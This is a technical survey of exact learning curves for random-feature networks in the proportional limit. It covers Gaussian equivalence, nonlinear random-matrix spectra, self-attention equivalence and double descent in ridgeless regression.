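# Universality of learning curves when network width grows in proportion to sample size

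## The models, the limit and the meanings of universality

A learning curve shows how the error of a trained model changes with the number of training samples. For a neural network, the error also depends on the width, which is the number of hidden neurons. In practice the width and the number of samples are often both large and of comparable size; a network may have half as many neurons as samples, or five times as many. Theories that send one of these numbers to infinity while holding the other fixed are poor guides to this case. Since the late 2010s, statisticians and physicists have computed exact learning curves for it by letting the number of samples $n$, the input dimension $d$ and the width $p$ grow together in fixed proportion. Many of these curves are universal, meaning that they stay the same if one replaces the nonlinear outputs of the hidden neurons with Gaussian random variables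 that have the same means and covariances.

### Networks, training and error

A two-layer network turns an input vector $x$ with $d$ entries into the number

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

The activation function $\sigma$ is fixed and nonlinear, for instance the ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$. The first-layer weights $w_j$ are the rows of a $p\times d$ matrix $W$, and the numbers $a_j$ are the output weights. The hidden outputs $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ are the features.

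Training here means empirical risk minimisation. Given samples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, one picks the weights that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|a\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is a loss function and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. With the squared loss this is ridge regression; with labels of $\pm1$ the logistic loss is the usual choice. The training error is the average loss on the samples at the minimum, and the test error is the expected loss on a fresh sample from the same source. Conventions vary a little, which matters when one compares plots. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, count the penalty as part of the training error, while Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, measure the test error against the noiseless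 target, so that it comes out lower by the variance of the label noise.

If both layers are trained, the minimisation is not convex and exact analysis is hard. Most of the theory therefore starts from the random features model, in which $W$ is drawn at random once, independently of the data, and then held fixed while the output weights are trained. The network is then linear in the trained weights, so with a convex loss and $\lambda>0$ there is exactly one minimiser. The model dates from the mid-2000s. Its inventors meant it as an approximation to kernel methods that needed less computation, as Loureiro (2024) recounts in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*. It also describes a neural network whose hidden-layer weights have stayed at their initial values.

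In the teacher-student setting, a known model, the teacher, generates the labels, and the student network learns from them. Hu and Lu take Gaussian inputs with independent entries of variance 1, and labels $y=\theta(\xi\cdot x)$, where $\xi$ is a fixed unit vector hidden from the student and $\theta$ is a function of one variable. This is called a single-index target because it depends on the input through only one direction. Choosing $\theta$ as the identity gives linear regression, and choosing the sign function gives classification. The setting is artificial so that the test error can be calculated. In what follows, the entries of $W$ have variance $1/d$, so each $w_j$ has length close to 1 and each $w_j\cdot x$ is close to a standard Gaussian variable.

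### Three limits

At finite sizes, the test error is random because it depends on the draw of data and weights. Exact formulas require a limit in which this randomness averages out, and which effects remain in the formulas depends on the limit chosen.

Classical statistics lets $n$ grow while $d$ and $p$ stay fixed. The fitted weights then converge, and the test error approaches the lowest error that any choice of output weights can reach. This limit still shows how a wider network can approximate the target better, but it does not show overfitting, because the samples far outnumber the parameters. For ordinary linear regression with $d$ uncorrelated inputs, label noise of variance $s^2$ and no penalty, the classical formula for the excess test error (the part above the noise) is $s^2 d/n$. In the proportional limit Loureiro derives $s^2 d/(n-d)$ for $n>d$. With ten samples per input the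 two are nearly the same, $0.10\,s^2$ and $0.11\,s^2$. With two samples per input they are $0.5\,s^2$ and $s^2$, and with 1.1 they are about $0.9\,s^2$ and $10\,s^2$. The true error diverges at $n=d$, the interpolation threshold, where the model can just fit the training data exactly, but the classical formula gives only $s^2$ there.

The opposite choice is to let the width grow while $n$ and $d$ stay fixed. By the law of large numbers,

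$$\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^p \sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')\;\longrightarrow\; K(x,x')=\mathbb E_w\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big],$$

and ridge regression on the features turns into kernel ridge regression, a method that uses the network only through the fixed similarity function $K$. The nonlinearity of the activation survives in $K$, and so does the dependence on sample size. The width drops out. No formula in this limit can distinguish 500 neurons from 1,000, or show the peak in test error that appears when $p$ passes $n$. (When all the layers of a Bayesian network learn, finite width also changes the kernel itself, a correction with a theory of its own.)

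In the proportional limit, $n$, $d$ and $p$ go to infinity while $n/d$ and $p/d$ stay fixed, and the limiting test error depends on both ratios. Mei and Montanari proved a formula for the test error of random-feature ridge regression in this limit. For a ReLU network with $n/d=3$, the formula matches the simulated error across the whole range of widths, including the peak at $p=n$ and the descent beyond it.

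There is a price, and it falls on the target function. A linear function of $d$ inputs has $d$ coefficients, whereas a quadratic one has about $d^2/2$, and a number of samples proportional to $d$ is nowhere near enough to estimate those. Suppose the target has a linear part of power $F_1^2$ and a nonlinear part of power $F_*^2$, and the labels carry noise of variance $\tau^2$. If one counts the noise in the test error, Mei and Montanari's result reads

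$$\text{test error}\;\to\; F_1^2\,B+(F_*^2+\tau^2)(1+V),$$

where $B$ and $V$ are functions of $n/d$, $p/d$, the penalty and the activation. The nonlinear part of the target and the noise enter only through their sum, so that for the student the one is as unlearnable as the other. Mei and Montanari illustrated this with $d=100$, $n=300$ and three targets: $x_1$ with noise of variance 0.5, and then, with no noise at all, $x_1+(x_1^2-1)/2$ and $x_1+x_1x_2/\sqrt2$. The nonlinear terms also have variance 0.5, and the three curves of test error against width lay almost on top of each other.

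Making the network wider cannot bring the error below $F_*^2$, even if one takes the proportional limit first and then lets $p/d$ grow, which describes a network much wider than $d$ but not infinitely wide. This is a serious limitation for a theory of neural networks, which are appealing because they fit nonlinear functions.

A dataset does not determine which limit applies to it. Loureiro's example is MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with $n=70{,}000$ images of $d=784$ pixels. Here $n$ is about $89d$, but it also lies between $d^{1.5}\approx 22{,}000$ and $d^2\approx 615{,}000$. Loureiro's pragmatic answer is that in many problems the formula from a tractable limit is close to the finite-size result, though this has to be checked in each case.

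### The Gaussian surrogate

The activation function enters the proportional limit through three numbers. They come from an expansion in Hermite polynomials, which begin $1$, $t$, $t^2-1$ and which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution: if $G$ is a standard Gaussian variable, the product of any two different ones has mean zero. Expanding $\sigma$ in them splits it into a constant, a linear part and a remainder that are mutually uncorrelated. The sizes of the pieces are

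$$\mu_0=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)],\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb E[G\,\sigma(G)],\qquad \mu_*^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2 .$$

The first two are the constant and linear Hermite coefficients. The number $\mu_*$ gathers up everything of degree two and higher.

For the ReLU all three are short calculations. Only positive values of $G$ contribute, so $\mu_0$ is the integral of $t$ against the Gaussian density from zero upwards, which equals $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$. For $\mu_1$ the integrand is $t^2$ over the same half-line, half the variance of $G$, which gives $\mu_1=0.5$. The mean square $\mathbb E[\sigma(G)^2]$ is the same integral and also equals $0.5$. Hence

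$$\mu_*^2=\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}-\tfrac14\approx 0.091,\qquad \mu_*\approx0.301 .$$

About 73% of the variance of a ReLU neuron is therefore linear in its input. The expansion in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) has only even-degree terms beyond the linear one, and the quadratic term accounts for about 0.080 of the remaining variance of 0.091. For an odd activation such as the hyperbolic tangent, $\mu_0=0$.

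The surrogate replaces the feature vector $\sigma(Wx)$ by

$$g=\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1 Wx+\mu_* z ,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and $z$ is a vector of $p$ independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn afresh for every input and independent of it. For a ReLU network each surrogate feature is $0.399+0.5\,(w_j\cdot x)+0.301\,z_j$.

The constant term is the average output of a neuron, which is the same for all neurons and inputs and so carries no information. The term $\mu_1Wx$ is the linear response. It is the only part of the surrogate that depends on the input, and so the only part that carries information about the label. The last term stands in for the curvature of the activation. In the actual network, that curvature is completely determined by $x$, but it is uncorrelated with every linear function of $x$. Because two random weight vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimension,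 with $w_j\cdot w_k$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, the curved parts of two neurons are also almost uncorrelated with each other. Their means and covariances therefore nearly match those of independent noise on each neuron, which is why $\mu_*$ is called the effective noise.

Gaussian equivalence is the claim that training on the vectors $g$, with labels still computed from the same inputs $x$, leads to the same limiting training and test errors as training on the real features. Proving this takes more than showing that the covariances match. Individual features can have different distributions even when the errors agree. For example, a ReLU neuron is never negative and is exactly zero on half of all inputs, while its surrogate is negative about a quarter of the time.

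### Three claims under one name

Researchers use the word "universality" for several different statements. Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate three of them. Performance universality means that replacing the feature vectors with Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance leaves the limiting training and test errors unchanged. Gaussian equivalence, as defined above, is an example. Score universality means that the model's output on a fresh input, called the score, converges to a Gaussian variable. Minimiser universality means that the projections of the fitted weight vector on fixed directions become Gaussian.

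It is tempting to treat these as one fact seen from three sides, but there are cases where one holds and another fails. Ridge regression with a linear teacher is the cleanest. If the teacher's weights are $\theta^*$, the fitted weights are $\hat\theta$ and the features have second-moment matrix $\Sigma$, the squared test error is

$$(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)+\text{noise variance}.$$

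The distribution of a fresh input affects the test error only through $\Sigma$. $\hat\theta$ could still depend on other properties of the training distribution, but Yaakoubi and colleagues derive a limit in which only the mean and covariance of the training data matter, in line with earlier proofs for the squared loss. The score may still be far from Gaussian. Their example uses features with independent, two-peaked entries, $p=30$ and $n=50$, and a loss that varies from squared error to absolute error. With squared error, the Gaussian approximation predicted the test error correctly although the histogram of scores was plainly not Gaussian. Once they mixed in some absolute error, the prediction was wrong.

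Gaussian weights do not guarantee a Gaussian score either. Under minimiser universality the fitted vector is its mean plus a Gaussian fluctuation, and Yaakoubi and colleagues show that the score then behaves as

$$x\cdot\hat\theta\;\approx\; x\cdot\mu+\alpha z ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $\hat\theta$, $\alpha$ is a number and $z$ is an independent standard Gaussian variable (here $x$ stands for the features). The score is Gaussian exactly when $x\cdot\mu$ is. If $\mu$ spreads over many weakly dependent features, the central limit theorem usually makes it so. If $\mu$ leans on a few features, or lines up with some direction in which the data form clusters, the score inherits the shape of the data along that direction.

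The mix-up comes partly from the proofs. Montanari and Saeed in 2022, and later Mallory and colleagues, proved performance universality for broad classes of features, but under a condition on the directions that the fitted weights may take. Yaakoubi and colleagues point out that this condition, though it looks mild, amounts to assuming a Gaussian score. Readers who forget the condition will apply the theorem to data for which nobody has proved it. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds to the mix-up by loosely calling an approximately Gaussian score a necessary condition for Gaussian equivalence. The paper's own simulations, with $n$ and $p$ proportional to $d^2$, show that it is not necessary for every loss. With a single-index target, the scores were not Gaussian, yet the surrogate still gave the right test error as long as the training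 and test losses were both squared.

Minimiser universality has received the least attention. Heuristically, some form of the central limit theorem should apply, because the fitted vector solves an equation containing a sum of $n$ weakly dependent terms, one per sample. Yaakoubi and colleagues assumed minimiser universality. Louart (2026), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators*, has since proved a version for $p$ of order $n$, without requiring Gaussian or identically distributed samples. The proof requires a quadratic penalty and a loss whose curvature never drops below a positive constant. This excludes logistic regression, because its loss flattens for confident predictions.

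### Theorems, replica calculations and numerical matches

Exact learning curves rest on evidence of different strengths, and a single curve often has more than one sort behind it.

The theorems in this field hold only under narrow conditions. Mei and Montanari's theorem covers the ReLU, but only for ridge regression with a fixed positive penalty and with inputs and weights distributed uniformly on spheres. Hu and Lu prove Gaussian equivalence for general smooth convex losses, but only for odd activations with bounded derivatives. Neither result covers a ReLU network with the logistic loss. Loureiro therefore prefers the term Gaussian equivalence "principle", of which the various theorems are instances. Some theorems also depend on an unproved statement. For example, Yaakoubi and colleagues derive their formulas from a conjecture that extends a comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices to non-Gaussian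 data.

A replica calculation is a method from the statistical physics of disordered materials. One sets up a probability distribution over weight vectors that concentrates on the minimiser of the training objective, with normalising constant $Z$. The average of $\log Z$ over the data yields the errors, but it is hard to compute. The average of $Z^s$ for a whole number $s$ is easier, because it describes $s$ copies (replicas) of the model that share the same data. The calculation therefore finds $Z^s$ for whole $s$, treats the resulting formula as valid for all real $s$, and recovers the logarithm from

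$$\log Z=\lim_{s\to0}\frac{\partial}{\partial s}Z^s .$$

Loureiro identifies two steps that lack a general justification: extending the calculation from whole numbers to $s$ near zero, and exchanging that limit with $p\to\infty$. The calculation also needs a guess about how the copies overlap. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that every pair overlaps to the same degree, and this has been proved correct for convex training problems. But the method reduces a problem with $p$ unknown weights to equations for six numbers, and it handles many losses and Bayesian models together, which no rigorous technique does. Hu and Lu note that replica predictions for the Gaussian surrogate with general convex losses were made before they were proved.

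A numerical match, meaning a simulation that agrees with a predicted curve, often occurs in settings the proofs don't cover. Hu and Lu illustrate their result with the ReLU, which their theorem excludes, and at $d=200$ and $n=600$, averaged over 100 trials, the network and its surrogate already had very similar errors. Mei and Montanari's theorem treats the nonlinear part of the target as a random function, but their formula also held for the fixed quadratic targets in their experiment. A match cannot show that the prediction holds in settings nobody simulated, or rule out a small discrepancy that persists in the limit.

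Simulations show how large $n$ has to be, which the theorems leave open. The bound in Louart's main theorem on the distance from a Gaussian shrinks like $(\log n)^{13}/\sqrt n$. At a million samples the numerator is above $10^{14}$, so the bound is useless at that size, even if the Gaussian approximation is good.

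## The spectrum of a nonlinear feature matrix

Ridge regression is the convenient case for exact theory, because its fitted weights have an explicit formula, and through that formula the errors depend on the eigenvalues of the feature matrix. Collect the inputs as the columns of a $d\times n$ matrix $X$ and the features as the columns of the $p\times n$ matrix $\Phi=\sigma(WX)$, with $\sigma$ acting on each entry. For the loss $\tfrac12(y-f)^2$, the minimiser solves $(\Phi\Phi^\top/n+\lambda I)\,\hat a=\Phi y/n$. A short rearrangement gives the residuals on the training set:

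$$y-\Phi^\top\hat a=\lambda G\,y,\qquad G=\Big(\tfrac1n\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $G$ is the resolvent. Suppose the labels are pure noise of variance 1. The expected mean squared residual is then

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{n}\operatorname{Tr}G^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{\lambda}{s_i+\lambda}\Big)^2,$$

where the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi/n$. Ridge regression fits the noise along eigenvectors with $s_i$ well above $\lambda$ and hardly touches it along the others. Since $G^2=-\partial G/\partial\lambda$, it is enough to know the trace of $G$ as a function of $\lambda$, a relation that Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, give as the reason for studying these spectra. The test error also depends on how the eigenvectors lie relative to the target, so its formula requires traces of $G$ multiplied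 by other matrices.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The Stieltjes transform of a symmetric $p\times p$ matrix $M$ with eigenvalues $s_1,\dots,s_p$ is the function

$$m(z)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p\frac1{s_i-z}=\frac1p\operatorname{Tr}(M-zI)^{-1}.$$

At $z=-\lambda$, $m(z)$ is the trace used to calculate the ridge regression errors. Just above the real axis, at $z=x+i\eta$, its imaginary part is a sum of peaks of width $\eta$, one at each eigenvalue. The density of eigenvalues at $x$ is therefore the limit of $\operatorname{Im}m(x+i\eta)/\pi$ as $\eta$ shrinks to zero.

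For large random matrices, $m$ often solves a simple equation. Take the plainest case, in which the entries of $\Phi$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and set $M=\Phi\Phi^\top/n$ and $c=p/n$. Cheng and Singer (2012), in *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices*, obtain the equation by splitting off one data vector, and splitting off one neuron works the same way. Let $r$ be the last row of $\Phi$, let $\Phi'$ be the remaining rows and let $M'=\Phi'\Phi'^\top/n$. The formula for inverting a matrix in blocks gives

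$$\big[(M-zI)^{-1}\big]_{pp}=\frac{1}{\frac{|r|^2}{n}-z-\frac1{n^2}\,r^\top\Phi'^\top(M'-zI)^{-1}\Phi' r}.$$

For large $n$ the first term in the denominator is close to 1. The vector $r$ is independent of $\Phi'$, so the last term is close to its average over $r$, which is $\frac1n\operatorname{Tr}[M'(M'-zI)^{-1}]\approx c\,(1+zm)$. Losing one row barely changes $m$, and all diagonal entries of the resolvent behave alike. Hence

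$$m=\frac{1}{1-z-c-c\,z\,m},\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\,z\,m^2+(z+c-1)\,m+1=0 .$$

This quadratic has complex solutions, and so a positive density, exactly where $(z+c-1)^2<4cz$. That is the interval between $(1-\sqrt c)^2$ and $(1+\sqrt c)^2$, and the density on it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\big((1+\sqrt c)^2-x\big)\big(x-(1-\sqrt c)^2\big)}}{2\pi c\,x}.$$

Marchenko and Pastur published this law in 1967. With four samples per neuron, $c=\tfrac14$ and the edges are $0.25$ and $2.25$. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix equals 1, yet the largest sample eigenvalue is nine times the smallest. As $p$ approaches $n$, the lower edge falls to zero. Without a penalty, the fit then divides noise by eigenvalues close to zero, which is why the test error peaks at the interpolation threshold.

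### Through the activation function

The features of a network are not independent, since all of them are functions of the same $d$ inputs. The first results on such dependence concerned kernel matrices, where a function acts on the inner products of the data vectors. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied entries $f(x_i\cdot x_j/d)$ with $f$ smooth and $n$ proportional to $d$. Off the diagonal the argument has size about $1/\sqrt d$, so $f$ acts almost as its tangent line, and El Karoui proved that the kernel method becomes essentially linear. Cheng and Singer rescaled the function so that its argument stays of order 1 and the curvature survives. They expanded it in Hermite polynomials. The linear term contributes a Marchenko-Pastur law and the higher terms contribute a semicircle, the spectrum of a symmetric matrix of independent noise. (Lu and Yau (2022),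 in *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices*, extended the split to $n$ growing like a power of $d$.)

The feature matrix $\sigma(WX)$ splits in the same way. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ of squared length $d$, multiply the degree-$k$ Hermite parts of one neuron's outputs and average over its random weights: the result is proportional to $(x\cdot x'/d)^k$. For independent inputs this has size $d^{-k/2}$. A symmetric $n\times n$ matrix with random entries of size $\varepsilon$ has eigenvalues of order $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, so with $n$ proportional to $d$ the linear correlations are just strong enough to move the spectrum, while fluctuations of the quadratic ones vanish. For the spectrum, the curved part then acts as the effective noise of the Gaussian surrogate, here written for all inputs at once:

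$$\sigma(WX)\;\approx\;\mu_1\,WX+\mu_*\,Z,$$

where $Z$ has one column of noise per input. The constant $\mu_0$ is absent because it only adds a matrix of rank one, which produces one very large eigenvalue and leaves the rest of the histogram alone.

Historically the equation came before this explanation. Jeffrey Pennington and Pratik Worah derived it in 2017 for Gaussian $W$ and $X$, and Benigni and Péché proved it for independent entries whose tails decay fast enough. Péché (2019), in *A note on the Pennington-Worah distribution*, then identified its solution with the spectrum of a signal matrix plus noise. Dabo and Male (2024), in *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices*, call the phenomenon "linear plus chaos" and show that it persists when the variance changes from entry to entry. Let $g$ be the Stieltjes transform of $\Phi\Phi^\top/n$ for an activation with $\mu_0=0$,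 and write $s=1+zg$ and $t=g\,(1-\tfrac pn s)$. In the form that Piccolo and Schröder (2021), in *Analysis of one-hidden-layer Neural Networks via the Resolvent Method*, give it, the equation becomes

$$s=(\mu_1^2+\mu_*^2)\,t+\frac pd\,\mu_1^2\,t\,\big(\mu_*^2\,t-s\big).$$

It is quartic in $g$, and the activation enters only through $\mu_1^2$ and $\mu_*^2$. The mean squared eigenvalue gives a feel for it. Expanding the equation for large $z$ yields

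$$(\mu_1^2+\mu_*^2)^2\Big(1+\frac pn\Big)+\mu_1^4\,\frac pd .$$

The first term is the Marchenko-Pastur value for independent entries of the same variance, and the second is the extra spread from the shared inputs. With $p=n=d$, the mean squared eigenvalue is 2 times the squared mean for pure noise, 3 times for a linear network and about 2.54 times for a ReLU with its mean subtracted. (The ReLU itself falls outside the theorem of Benigni and Péché, which requires an analytic activation. Their conditions do admit its smooth relative, the softplus.)

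When $\mu_1=0$, the second term disappears and the spectrum is exactly the Marchenko-Pastur law. Pennington and Worah conjectured that such activations keep this law through every layer of a deep network and might speed up training, and Benigni and Péché proved the first part for bounded analytic activations. However, Piccolo and Schröder found that no activation preserves the spectrum from layer to layer once each neuron has a random bias, as in most real networks. Without the linear part, a student in the proportional limit also learns nothing about the target, which the spectrum does not show.

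These results describe the bulk of the spectrum, and a few eigenvalues may lie outside it without changing the limiting histogram. The quadratic correlations above have a positive mean of order $1/d$. Each row of the matrix contains $n$ of them, so together they produce one eigenvalue of order 1. Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, show that the largest eigenvalue may undergo a phase transition that depends on the activation and on the distributions of $W$ and $X$.

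### Several layers, before and after training

*Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) extended the theory to networks with any fixed number of layers, each of width proportional to $n$, and to inputs with dependent entries. It covers two $n\times n$ matrices, the conjugate kernel and the tangent kernel. The conjugate kernel contains the inner products of the last layer's features, so up to scale it is the matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ from ridge regression. The tangent kernel contains the inner products of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights. When the network is trained by continuous gradient descent on the squared loss, each eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is the instantaneous rate at which the error decays along the corresponding eigenvector.

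Their condition on the data requires the inputs to be approximately orthogonal rather than independent. After rescaling, every input must satisfy $\big|\|x_i\|^2-1\big|\le\varepsilon$ and every pair must satisfy $|x_i\cdot x_j|\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The largest singular value of $X$ and the sum of the squared deviations $(\|x_i\|^2-1)^2$ must also stay bounded. Independent Gaussian inputs, whose inner products are of order $\sqrt{\log n/d}$, easily satisfy these conditions, and so do many inputs with correlated entries.

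Scale the activation so that $\mu_0=0$ and $\mu_1^2+\mu_*^2=1$. Let $\rho_{k-1}$ be the limiting spectrum after layer $k-1$, starting from the spectrum of $X^\top X$, and let $\gamma$ be the ratio of $n$ to the width of layer $k$. To get $\rho_k$, one first replaces each eigenvalue $x$ by $\mu_*^2+\mu_1^2x$, which is the linear part plus noise again, and then solves

$$m(z)=\int\frac{d\nu(x)}{x\,\big(1-\gamma-\gamma z\,m(z)\big)-z},$$

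where $\nu$ is the distribution of the replaced eigenvalues. If they all equal 1, this is the earlier equation with $\gamma$ in place of $c$. The step describes the random distortion that finite width adds. With a linear activation, an infinitely wide network would pass on the spectrum of $X^\top X$ unchanged, whereas at width proportional to $n$ every layer smears it further. The tangent kernel has the same limiting spectrum as a weighted sum of the layers' conjugate kernels plus, for nonlinear activations, a multiple of the identity, which keeps its eigenvalues away from zero at the start of training.

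Fan and Wang tested the prediction on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with $d=3{,}072$, using five hidden layers of 10,000 neurons. Photographs resemble one another too much to satisfy the orthogonality condition, so they first removed the ten directions of greatest variance. The spectra of the conjugate and tangent kernels then matched the theory closely. On the original images, the conjugate kernel's spectrum still matched, but the tangent kernel's did not. El Karoui had warned a decade earlier that under the standard random-matrix models, data vectors are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, and that real data need not be either.

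The theorem covers only random weights. To see what training does, Fan and Wang trained a three-layer network of width 800 on 1,000 points from a sphere in 800 dimensions, labeled by the output of a single neuron. The bulk of each spectrum widened, and large isolated eigenvalues appeared. The first two eigenvectors of the trained conjugate kernel explained 96% of the variance of the labels, so most of what the network had learned lay outside what the theory for random weights describes. Later work derives such isolated eigenvalues exactly for a single gradient step.

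### Heavy-tailed weights and attention

The Hermite expansion requires each $w_j\cdot x$ to be close to Gaussian, which is true when it sums many small terms. Guionnet and Piccolo (2025), in *Global Law of Conjugate Kernel Random Matrices with Heavy-Tailed Weights*, study two kinds of weights for which this fails, partly because large trained networks often have heavy-tailed weights. The first kind is $\alpha$-stable with $\alpha<2$, which has infinite variance, and the second is sparse, with only a few nonzero entries per neuron. In the sparse case, if two neurons share an input such as $x_7$, it makes up a sizeable share of each sum however large $d$ is, so their outputs remain strongly correlated, including their nonlinear parts. For bounded, smooth, odd activations, the moments of the spectrum still converge, but the limit depends on the distributions of the weights and the data and on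 the whole activation function, and cannot be summarised by two numbers. Guionnet and Piccolo give formulas for the moments but no simpler matrix with the same spectrum.

Self-attention went wrong in a different way. In a transformer, attention mixes information between the $T$ tokens of a text. Each token has a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$ of dimension $d_k$, the scores are $S_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, and the attention matrix is

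$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta S_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{\beta S_{il}}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply a token concentrates on its highest scores. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner had modelled $A$ in 2025 by a matrix of independent positive entries with normalised rows, which leads to a Marchenko-Pastur law for the squared singular values. But scores in the same row share a query and scores in the same column share a key. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, proved that for orthonormal inputs, random weights and fixed $\beta$, with $T$ and $d_k$ growing in proportion, the correct equivalent (after subtracting the constant $1/T$ from each entry and multiplying by $\sqrt T$) is

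$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big(\beta\,S+\sqrt{e^{\beta^2}-1-\beta^2}\;Z\Big).$$

In attention, the queries correspond to $W$, the keys to $X$ and the exponential to the activation. The row sums hardly fluctuate, so normalising the rows changes little. Attention thus follows the linear-plus-noise rule, and the independent model failed because it dropped the linear part. That model puts the upper edge of the squared singular values at $4(e^{\beta^2}-1)$, about 6.87 for $\beta=1$, but the true edge is higher, as Hayase and colleagues confirmed in simulations with $T=1000$. The independent model therefore overstates the gap between the largest singular value and the rest. Researchers had proposed this gap as a cause of the outputs for different tokens becoming alike.

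At large $\beta$ the equivalence breaks down. With $\beta=50$ and $T=1000$, each query puts almost all its weight on one key, and the squared singular values cluster at the whole numbers $0,1,2,\dots$ because each is approximately the number of queries concentrated on a given key. Hayase and colleagues estimate heuristically that the breakdown occurs at $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{\log T}$. *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) extends the fixed-$\beta$ result to several attention matrices side by side. With random weights, orthogonal inputs and the dimensions of seven published models, including GPT-3, the eigenvalues of the network and its Gaussian equivalent differed by 0.24% to 2.82% on average.

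### Losses other than the squared loss

Hayase and Karakida also predicted, from the spectrum alone, how well ridge regression on the attention outputs recovers a random coefficient vector. For a general loss, the spectrum alone is not enough to make such a prediction, as a small example shows. Take one feature and two samples. In case A the feature equals 1 on both samples, and in case B it equals $\sqrt2$ on the first and 0 on the second. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0 in both cases. Let the labels be independent standard Gaussian noise, and fit one weight without a penalty. With least squares, the expected sum of squared residuals is 1 in both cases. The minimum sum of absolute residuals, however, is $|y_1-y_2|$ in case A, with mean 1.13, and $|y_2|$ in case B, with mean 0.80.

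A sum of squares is a squared length, and rotating the space of samples changes neither lengths nor the distribution of Gaussian noise. Other losses depend on the samples one by one. If $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of sample $i$ and $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss in the prediction, the fitted weights solve

$$\lambda\hat a=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell'\big(y_i,\hat a\cdot\phi_i\big)\,\phi_i .$$

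For the squared loss, this equation is linear in $\hat a$ and can be solved with the resolvent. For the logistic loss, the effect of a small change in $\hat a$ depends on the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i\ell''(y_i,\hat a\cdot\phi_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$, which weights each sample by the curvature of the loss at that sample's score. The eigenvalues of this matrix depend on the distribution of the scores, which the spectrum of $\Phi$ does not determine. Yaakoubi and colleagues' Gaussian prediction failed for two-peaked features once they mixed in absolute error, even though those features had independent entries and therefore the same limiting spectrum as Gaussian features of the same variance.

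## The exact learning curve of random-feature ridge regression

One can compute the whole learning curve for the squared loss. The learning curve of ordinary linear regression has much of the same shape, and the Marchenko-Pastur equation is almost enough to derive it.

### Linear regression without a penalty

Let the inputs have $d$ independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. Let the labels be $\beta\cdot x$ plus noise, with $\|\beta\|^2=1$ and noise variance 0.25, and write $g=d/n$. For $g<1$, least squares has a single solution. For $g>1$, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the convention is to take the shortest. Ridge regression converges to this minimum-norm solution as the penalty goes to zero, and gradient descent also ends there if it starts from zero. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*,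 give the limiting excess error, meaning the part above the label noise:

$$\frac{0.25\,g}{1-g}\quad(g<1),\qquad\qquad \Big(1-\frac1g\Big)+\frac{0.25}{g-1}\quad(g>1).$$

Below $g=1$, where this is Loureiro's formula again, the fit has no bias, and the error is $0.25/n$ times the trace of the inverse sample covariance matrix. The Marchenko-Pastur equation with $c=g$ and $z=0$ reduces to $m=1/(1-g)$, so the error is $0.25\,g\,m$. Above $g=1$, the minimum-norm solution lies in the span of the $n$ samples, a random $n$-dimensional subspace that contains on average a share $n/d=1/g$ of $\|\beta\|^2$. The missing share $1-1/g$ is the bias. The variance shrinks as $g$ grows because a shorter vector can fit the same noise when more coordinates are available.

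| $g=d/n$ | bias | variance | excess error | with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

A predictor that always outputs zero has error 1, so at $g=0.9$ least squares is worse than useless. At $g=2$ the error is down to 0.75, its lowest value beyond the peak, and from there it creeps up towards 1. In 2018 Belkin and colleagues gave the name double descent to curves that peak at the interpolation threshold and then fall again, which they had observed in neural networks and random forests. (The usual picture has a U-shaped curve before the peak. Here the error only rises, because the model contains the true function from the start.)

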